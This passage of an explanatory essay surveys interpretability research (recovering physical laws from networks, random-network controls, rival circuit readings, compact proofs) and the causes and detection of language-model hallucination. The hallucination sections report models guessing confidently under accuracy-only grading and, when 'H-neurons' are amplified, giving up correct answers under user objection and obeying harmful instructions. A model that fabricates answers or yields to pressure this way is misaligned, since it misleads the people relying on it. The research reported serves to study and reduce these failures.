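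This explanation doesn't account for two of their other results. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass didn't matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses. This time the search returned *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which is also wrong.

The search can fail even when a model is mostly right. Tan and colleagues ran PySR on Llama 3.2 1B's answers to additions of three-digit numbers. The correct formula, *x*₀ + *x*₁, was among the candidates, but a long formula with a sine and several reciprocals scored better. They take this to mean that the model usually adds correctly but makes some systematic errors. A strange formula can therefore come from a small departure from a simple law, so it is worth checking how well the simple law fits before rejecting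 it. The comparison model in the orbit experiment shows that PySR can find Newton's law in accurate predictions, but it doesn't show how many errors would prevent this.

The inductive bias probe has a different limitation, clearest in the results for Othello, where it missed something useful that a transformer had learned about the board. Vafa and colleagues used two scores, each scaled so that 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One measures how consistently a fine-tuned model gives the same output for move sequences that lead to the same board, and the other measures how well it separates different boards. They compared a transformer that had first learned to predict moves with one that started from random weights. The earlier training left the first score almost unchanged, at 0.70 instead of 0.71, and lowered the second from 0.84 to 0.62. But it raised accuracy from 75 to 96 percent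 on a new task, judging which colour had more pieces.

Part of the explanation is that different boards can allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the models were more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right moves. By contrast, researchers using probes, such as the tensor product probe described earlier, have read the board from an Othello transformer's activations and changed its moves by editing those activations. These findings are compatible because a network can store the state and use it to choose moves without relying on it when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

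The evidence supports only the conclusion that the orbit model, after fine-tuning, did not calculate forces by Newton's law, even where it had enough information to do so. The experiments leave open whether some part of the original network held a quantity close to the force, or whether the model had learned Kepler's law instead. Settling the second question would require running the same tests with the dimensions of the ellipse as the state.

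### Laws that people may not understand

Mario Krenn, who works on AI methods for physics at the University of Tübingen, worries about what happens when recovery succeeds. Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future, and calls this the "dystopia of future science". The remark appears in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises Grace Huckins's "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?", a book excerpt that *MIT Technology Review* published on 30 November 2026.

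There may already be an example in engineering. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* describes an AI-generated design for a gravitational-wave detector that improves on existing ones, although nobody understands why it works. Physicists can inspect every part of such a design, so hidden parts can't be the reason they don't understand it.

A short formula can also be hard to interpret. SymTorch's three equations for the Lorenz system contain only sums and products, but their variables are coordinates that the network constructed. Tan and colleagues could interpret the equations because they already knew the original system and could convert the equations back to its coordinates. For an unknown system, a physicist would have the equations without knowing what the variables measured.

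Krenn thinks other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried teaching people a network's concepts directly. Kim had chess grandmasters solve puzzles built around ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without explaining the ideas in words. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested they partly understood the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely. According to the Newsroom America excerpt, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their peers.

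## Testing a proposed law against chance, rival readings and other networks

A law can fit a network well and still be wrong, because the match may be due to chance or a different law may fit equally well. The remaining checks therefore test the proposed law against an untrained network, a competing account of the same network, or a second network trained on the same task.

### Untrained networks

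In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the analysis checked many places without correcting for chance matches.

Méloux and colleagues, who named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after this study, recommend a similar check for neural networks. Give the network random weights, so that it can't contain a learned mechanism, and run the whole method on it again. After doing this for many random networks, calculate

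*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small *p* means that the trained network's score would be unusual for an untrained one. If 20 random networks all score lower, *p* is 1/21, or just under 5 percent.

In BERT, an early language model from Google, probes trained on each layer's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. However, no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random networks. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the same layers in the random networks.

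A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn to associate a word like *awful* with bad reviews. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that training put the information in BERT, though the control doesn't show that BERT lacks it. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the initial vectors for place names already predicted latitude and longitude with an *R*² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 and the trained layers raised it slightly, so training the layers helped, but much less than the raw score suggests.

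Méloux and colleagues list methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks, including sparse autoencoders, heat maps of important pixels and searches for circuits. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well it could use the description to pick out the tokens that activated the feature. In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained original, but the gap was wider in small models.

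In random networks, though, most features responded to only one token or a few in every layer, while in trained networks, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens. A high score for descriptions therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything complicated. Nor does the 95 percent that Tigges and colleagues reported for descriptions of neurons, unless descriptions from a random network score clearly lower.

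In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. The result is less damaging than the scores suggest, because one version let training change each feature's direction as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. At that limit, a vector of length 1 still has a component of 0.6 at right angles to the starting point, which training can set.

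Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They mixed 3,200 known features into lists of 100 numbers. About 20 features were active in each list, and some were much more common than others. All four kinds of autoencoder reproduced the lists fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best found 43 percent.

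Intervention tests can fail the random-network check too. In an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, researchers patch the activations that supposedly hold one of an algorithm's variables and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To locate the variable, they often train a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task.

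They then tried a flexible map on Pythia models that had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". The interventions worked 100 percent of the time, even in models with random weights that could not do the task, so the map must have supplied the ability. A linear map came close to 100 percent only in the fully trained model. The edits that McCoy and colleagues made with their symbolic equation are less open to this objection, because the equation's mixing step is linear and nobody trained it to make the edits succeed.

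Another control takes less computation. It keeps the trained network and randomises the choice of parts. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a circuit of six attention heads, out of 16, in a network that classifies the sprays of particles from collisions. With the other ten heads switched off, the network scored 0.953, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well. That gives a *p* of 4.5 percent, below the usual 5 percent threshold. But there are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16, so at a rate of eight in 200, about 320 of them would do at least as well as the chosen circuit.

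### Rival readings of one network

Some rival readings are harmless because they differ only in how they scale the weights. For example, 3·ReLU(2*x*) and ReLU(6*x*) both equal 6*x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. In He and colleagues' ReLU network, only the product αβ affects what a neuron contributes to the scores, so α has no meaning on its own.

Other rivals disagree about how the network works. XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and there are several ways to build it from simpler logic gates, such as

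(*x* OR *y*) AND NOT (*x* AND *y*)

(*x* AND NOT *y*) OR (*y* AND NOT *x*)

The answers are the same, but the steps differ. When both inputs are 1, *x* OR *y* and *x* AND *y* are both 1, but *x* AND NOT *y* and *y* AND NOT *x* are both 0.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR and asked which algorithm it used. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could examine every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate without contradicting its activations. They found an average of 536 labelings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations of the same network in total.

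Several labels can correctly describe one neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count an activation of 1 or 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on".

Méloux, Portet and colleagues started from the algorithm and still found more than one explanation that fit. They tested two algorithms with interchange interventions. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to match them to the network's neurons.

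Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of labelled circuits was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations than networks that computed only one, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models do many things, which might likewise reduce the number of explanations, but nobody has shown that it does. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

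The totals make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a perfect circuit with a harmless connection added counts as another perfect circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a description has few chances to fail.

In the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues use an even smaller example to show which tests can eliminate rivals. Two units, A and B, each copy the input *x*, and the output is A OR B. Removing either unit leaves the output unchanged, so A alone and B alone are both perfect circuits. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit can't decide between them. Setting A to 1 while *x* is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out the circuit with only B because it predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, so the correct account must include both units.

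Intervening on a part that the law leaves out can therefore show that the law is wrong, even if removing that part has no effect. In a large network it is hard to know which parts to try, because some take over only when others fail.

Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a network's answers could likewise use whichever explanation is convenient. The difference between explanations matters if someone plans to edit the network. An engineer who removed B and expected the output to stop would be wrong if A alone could also produce it. In such a case, researchers should report all the surviving explanations, for instance by stating that either A or B is enough.

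### Proofs built from a reading

All these tests rely on samples, unless the network is small enough to try every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an account of how a network works to prove a minimum accuracy over all its inputs.

In one study, 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, were trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The proposed account is that the head attends more to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are 39, the 40 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53 percent, of the attention.

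The simplest proof tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy but uses no knowledge of the mechanism. A shorter proof uses the transformer's structure to show that correct answers on some inputs guarantee correct answers on others. For example, to prove that the model is right about 9, 5, 3, 7, it is enough to check inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as 9, 5, 5, 7 and 9, 3, 3, 7, in the possible orders. The shortest proofs also treat many small numbers together, because attention depends mainly on a number's size.

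| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the full account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column gives Gross and colleagues' measure of understanding. It is roughly how many numbers one would still have to look up to describe the model completely, if the assumptions in the proof are right. Without any account of the mechanism, one would have to look up 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or about 1.1 billion numbers.

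Better understanding of a network allows a shorter proof, because each general fact replaces many separate checks. If nobody knows such a fact about some part of the network, the proof has to work through that part's cases one by one. Gross and colleagues could not do much to shorten the section of their proof that covers copying, and they had no detailed account of how the weights do the copying.

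The guaranteed accuracy tests whether the account is true. Wherever the account leaves something out, the proof has to use the worst possible value, so an inaccurate account gives a low guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention came close to a single pattern based on size.

But a low guarantee doesn't show that an account is wrong. These models get 99.92 percent of inputs right in the way described, yet the shortest proof in the table guarantees only 70.2 percent, and would guarantee only 35 percent without one technique for combining bounds. The main obstacle is small errors with no visible structure. A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random. A proof must allow for errors that all have the same sign unless someone can explain why that doesn't happen.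 When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

According to *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), this method can in principle grade any causal account of a network, however researchers found it. The paper cites two later studies in the same line, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Gross and colleagues had not tried networks with MLP blocks, and they say their proofs gave no new kind of insight into the models. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. These estimates would avoid the problem of accumulating errors, but they would not be proofs.

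### Computations with no short account

Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* gives a reason to doubt that a better explanation always exists for the parts of a network that make proofs long. It links machine learning to computational irreducibility, which means that there is no quicker way to find out what a process will do than to run every step. On this view, training samples from the huge variety of things that simple programs happen to do and keeps a computation that works, much as biological evolution does, rather than assembling a mechanism as an engineer would. The summary of Wolfram's book on the subject adds that some of machine learning's successes may therefore resist explanation, and that the field may never have a simple unifying theory.

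In Gray's row of cells, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells made up of itself and its two neighbours are 1. This process has a shortcut. A cell's value after 1,024 steps depends on only three of the original cells: the one in the same place and the ones 1,024 places to its left and right. If an odd number of them are 1, the cell is 1. Many other rules of the same length have no known shortcut.

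Irreducibility limits how quickly anyone can predict the result, but a short law could still describe each step. The argument counts against explicit laws only if the steps are also arbitrary, so that describing them completely takes nearly as much space as listing the weights.

Wolfram's argument is hard to test for a particular network. There is no general procedure for proving that something has no shorter description, so failing to find a law proves little. Finding one does count against the argument, at least for that network. For example, He and colleagues found a short law for modular addition in weights that nobody designed. Wolfram could reply that addition already has a simple formula, and that recognising a face or finishing a sentence may not.

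Comparing separate training runs is a better test. If training keeps whatever happens to work, runs that start from different random weights should often end with unrelated methods. If they repeatedly end with the same method, something about the task or the training must favour it.

### Whether separate runs find the same algorithm

Gross and colleagues' 151 transformers started from different random weights, and all of them found the largest number in the same way. The attention pattern based on a number's size was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern.

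Modular addition seemed to be a counterexample. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that small changes in a transformer's design led it to one of two algorithms, which they called the Clock and the Pizza. Both place the two inputs on a circle, at angles *a* and *b*. The Clock is Nanda and colleagues' method, which finds the point at angle *a* + *b*. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two inputs, and a standard identity gives its horizontal position:

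½(cos *a* + cos *b*) = cos((*a* − *b*)/2) × cos((*a* + *b*)/2)

The vertical position has the same form, with a sine in place of the last cosine. The midpoint therefore lies on the line through the centre at half the angle *a* + *b*, which is enough to work out the sum. But if the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is the centre and gives no direction. A Pizza network needs its other frequencies for those pairs, whereas a Clock network does not. Some networks contained both algorithms.

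In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

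A prime modulus such as 23 has no smaller factors to form these groups, but waves can form similar ones. A cosine that completes five cycles over the numbers 0 to 22 is highest at 0, where it equals 1, followed by 9 and 14 at 0.96 and 5 and 18 at 0.85. It is positive for 11 of the 23 numbers. A neuron that follows this wave narrows the answer to roughly half the possibilities, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it further. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset.

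The theory also predicts that a number of frequencies proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the modulus, is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. Multiplying *n* by ten therefore adds a fixed number of frequencies. McCracken et al. found this pattern in networks of several designs. The network in He et al. instead uses every available frequency, which McCracken et al. would expect from a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable vectors for its inputs.

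Whether this counts as agreement depends on how detailed the law needs to be. The abstract algorithm predicts the number of frequencies and the groups of numbers that activate a neuron. It doesn't predict that a Pizza network will have trouble with inputs on opposite sides of the circle, so foreseeing those errors requires the more specific account. A law that covers more networks usually predicts less about each one.

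A claim of this kind can also be false. McCracken and colleagues recount an earlier proposal that networks use one method both for modular addition and for combining permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Other researchers then trained networks on permutations under the same conditions and found a different method. McCracken and colleagues think their own account fits both tasks, but they leave its extension beyond modular addition as a conjecture for others to test.

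These results count against the strong form of Wolfram's argument, at least for small mathematical tasks. Different training runs can produce different algorithms, but those algorithms are closely related. Language models are harder to compare in this way because nobody has a full account of even one.

### Comparing weights directly

Researchers may be able to look for agreement between networks without first working out any algorithm, by writing each network's weights as one long vector and comparing the vectors. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that such vectors vary mostly along a small set of shared directions. If ten directions were enough, for example, ten numbers would specify a new network, given the average network and the directions. Its experiments include image classifiers, the image generator StyleGAN2 and a generator of 3D shapes trained from scratch.

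Any 20 weight vectors can be written exactly as combinations of 20 directions, so the directions should be tested on a network that wasn't used to find them. Networks fine-tuned from the same original will resemble each other because they inherited most of their weights. Agreement between separately trained networks would therefore be better evidence that training favours certain weights. Such networks can have the same neurons in a different order, however, which hides any resemblance until the neurons are matched.

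Even so, a shared direction is not an explicit law, because it is another list with as many numbers as the network has weights, and no one knows what it does until someone interprets it. It could save work, though, because an interpretation of one direction might apply to every network that uses it.

In *Additive Analogies Reveal Compositional Structure in Neural Network Weights*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2025) showed that differences between weight vectors can be meaningful. In a well-known result about word vectors, the vector for *king* minus the one for *man* plus the one for *woman* is close to the one for *queen*. Tenenbaum and McCoy added and subtracted the weights of whole networks in the same way and produced networks with new functions. For example, one might take the weights of a network that reverses lists of letters, subtract those of one that copies lists of letters, and add those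 of one that copies lists of digits. If the analogy worked, the resulting network would reverse lists of digits.

This is closer to a law than a shared direction is, because it predicts what an unfamiliar set of weights will do. It also passes a fairly strict test, since most ways of combining the weights of several networks would produce a useless network. But Tenenbaum and McCoy's one-page abstract gives no success rates, and the method can work only if the networks keep corresponding neurons in the same places. The method also treats each network as a unit, so it doesn't explain how the weights reverse a list.

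Scaling laws also describe regularities across networks, predicting a network's overall performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Liu and colleagues' formula similarly relates vocabulary size and data to the accuracy of a model's stored positions. Someone could know such a formula exactly without knowing how any of the networks work. By contrast, He and colleagues' waves predict the score that one network gives to each answer for 7 + 20, but not how much data another network would need to learn the same task. McCracken and colleagues' logarithmic rule connects these two kinds of law because it describes a trend across networks but follows from an account of what the neurons inside each one compute.

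## Opacity and hallucination

A neural network stores facts in numbers that nobody wrote, rather than in entries that someone can look up, check and correct, as in a database. If this is why chatbots fluently state falsehoods, restating their weights as explicit laws would do much to fix the problem. But the causes may instead lie in the data and in how developers train and test models, in which case unreadable weights only make the errors harder to predict, detect and correct.

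### Facts that leave no pattern

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain hallucination statistically. They start with base models, which have been trained only to imitate a large collection of text. Spelling follows patterns, so a base model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen. But a birthday can't be worked out from a person's name, so a model that hasn't read the date can only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

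Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, we can estimate that about 20 percent of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A base model learns to state dates about as often as its training text does, so it states dates for these people too, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. If people come up in questions as often as they do in the text, the model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. These errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. The model may well memorise a birthday that appears once, and the single mentions are used only to estimate how common the missing birthdays are.

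The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of single mentions, *N* is the number of training statements, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures how badly the model is calibrated. If *s* is 20 percent and δ is zero, the bound is 18.0 percent for 100 million statements but 7.7 percent for one million, so "about 20 percent" requires a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method comes close to this bound, with an error rate of at most 20.1 percent for 100 million statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version that did not allow for questions or for the answer "I don't know".

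A more general bound covers other kinds of error. Mix true statements from the data with an equal number of random false ones, and use the model to sort them. It counts a statement as true if it gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. With *V* possible true statements,

error rate ≥ 2 × share of the mixture sorted wrongly − *V*/*E* − δ

The factor of two arises because each false statement makes up 1/(2*E*) of the mixture, but if the model sorts it as true, the model produces it with a probability above 1/*E*, at least twice as much. If the model sorts true statements as false, calibration requires a matching share of its own output to fall below the threshold. True statements can account for at most *V*/*E* of the output below the threshold, so the rest must be false.

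Calibration here means that the model's output lands above the threshold as often as the training data does, and δ is the difference between the two frequencies. Ordinary training keeps δ small. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by one constant would lower the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement.

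A program made of readable rules would face the same bound as a transformer or any other neural network if it imitated the same text and was equally well calibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound because its δ is large, so Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

### Why tests preserve the guesses

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucination, but then usually judge them by accuracy. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers only as right or wrong.

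"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. For *t* = 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75.

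Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy for hallucination. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table shows results as percentages of all questions. The percentage of wrong answers is the plain accuracy minus a score that deducts a point for each error.

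| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers without anyone looking inside the models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high place on a leaderboard would leave it out. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Stating the penalty alone did not make the models cautious enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no check, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

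### What current rates count

These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Gemini 3 Pro had the fewest wrong answers as a share of all questions, at 28 percent. But it almost never declined to answer, so it gave wrong answers to about 97 percent of the questions it didn't get right. For Claude Opus 4.5, which declined to answer about a third of all questions, that figure was about 48 percent.

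The AA-Omniscience benchmark uses the second kind of rate, which leaves out the questions a model got right. According to Live in the Future, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded a hallucination rate of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and an accuracy of 57 percent, then the highest on that test. The model therefore answered about 37 percent of all questions incorrectly. Newer models have since appeared.

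Hallucination rates depend just as much on the subject of the questions. *HalluScan* (2026) found rates of 2.5 percent on commonsense questions, 74 percent on open-domain questions and 93 percent on scientific ones. Other tests give a model a document and count statements that the document does not support, whether or not they are true. No single figure can therefore describe how often language models hallucinate.

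### Readable systems that give false answers

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It avoids hallucination because it declines to answer, not because people can read all of it. If someone added a rule to pick a random date whenever a birthday was missing from the database, the system would constantly make up birthdays, and anyone could see why. Even without that rule, it would give a false answer wherever an entry was false. Base models also repeat errors from their training text.

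Some readable systems fail because their rules are too simple. A trigram model, a common design in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. It is essentially a table of how often words follow one another, and every entry has an obvious meaning. But "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model gives both the same probabilities for the next word. If the two openings are equally common and the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong half the time.

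An error can also disappear without anyone making the system more readable or restating its weights as rules. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as tokens such as EEP and SEE, so its input does not directly show the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

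### A refusal that familiarity switches off

The statistical account predicts roughly how many errors a base model makes. Examining a model's activations can show why it answers a particular question when it should decline. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, and the model completed it with "pickleball". A base model should do this, since such text normally continues with a sport. When they asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

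The chat format activates a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "can't answer", so Claude refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers become active and suppress the refusal, so Claude can answer "basketball".

Written as an explicit rule, this would be "decline to answer, unless the subject is familiar". The rule is short and readable, but familiarity is the wrong condition, because a model can be familiar with a person without having learned the fact in question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, Claude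 declined to answer. Claude had declined without any suppression when they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team whose name is less familiar.

Interventions on the other examples mostly fit the rule. Activating the known-answer features made Claude name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made Claude express uncertainty. However, activating the unknown-name features did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than normal activations to have interesting effects. The rule therefore describes only part of the mechanism.

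Still, unlike the birthday bound, it predicts that false answers should cluster around well-known subjects and little-known details. A few examples can't establish how often this happens. Someone would have to measure the known-answer features across many names and check whether they predict the errors.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for a more general signal. They had models answer trivia questions ten times each, and for each model kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. For the words that contained the answer, they measured each neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it added, divided by the length of its MLP block's total output. They trained a classifier to predict hallucination from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. The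 H-neurons are the neurons with positive weights in this classifier.

In six models, the classifiers used 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons. The tests had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. On new trivia questions, the classifiers scored 70 to 84 percent, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On biomedical questions, which were not used in training, they scored 66 to 76 percent. On questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", scores ranged from 97 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which was worse than the classifier that used random neurons.

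Amplifying the H-neurons generally made models more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons promote compliance in general, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. The classifiers also worked on the base models, which suggests that the neurons develop before any chat training. This is consistent with the statistical account, in which learning to imitate text is enough to make a model guess. Gao and colleagues add that simply turning the neurons up or down is not an effective way to control hallucination.

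Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two small models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers for Gemma scored 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

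However, hallucination could not be traced to the selected neurons alone. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had ignored. When two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, on average only 45 to 69 percent of the neurons selected in either of two runs were selected in both. As with the rival circuits for XOR, we can't tell from good predictions alone which neurons the model relies on.

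Switching off the selected neurons caused a small but statistically significant drop in accuracy, even though these neurons are associated with hallucination. The share of correct answers fell by 2.4 percentage points for Gemma on trivia and by 0.9 for MedGemma on biomedical questions. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the models may have declined more questions, including some they would have guessed correctly. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from an increase in false answers.

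### Detectors and new topics

No neuron was selected in all three of Gemma's question sets, and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. It trained classifiers on six fields of knowledge in five models and tested each classifier on every field. In all five models, classifiers performed worse outside the field they were trained on, and classifiers for different fields relied on different neurons.

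Detectors that use whole activation vectors have the same difficulty. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compared several statistics of a model's internal vectors. For the most severe errors, the best ones reached an AUROC of 0.92 in mathematics. A different statistic was best in history and counting, where it reached only 0.75 and 0.65. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used a linear probe to find statements that a source text does not support. The probe's F1 score combines the share of hallucinations it catches with the share of its alarms that are right. With Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.98 on news summaries but 0.70 on artificially constructed contradictions.

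*Grounding Probes* (2026) shows that, for at least one task, a detector does not need the activations of the model that wrote the text, even though those activations might contain a signal that the model is guessing. It had a second model read the source and the finished text, then trained probes on that model's activations to find statements the source does not support. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 across all the test material and 0.86 averaged over types of task. A careful reader can find unsupported statements without knowing anything about the writer, so a good detector of this kind is no evidence that someone has found the mechanism that produces them in the writing model.

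When hallucinations are rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct statements. If half of 1,000 statements are hallucinated, it raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 100 are hallucinated, it raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. In *Grounding Probes*, the F1 score was 0.76 overall but only about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in roughly 10 percent of cases.

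### Using detectors in training

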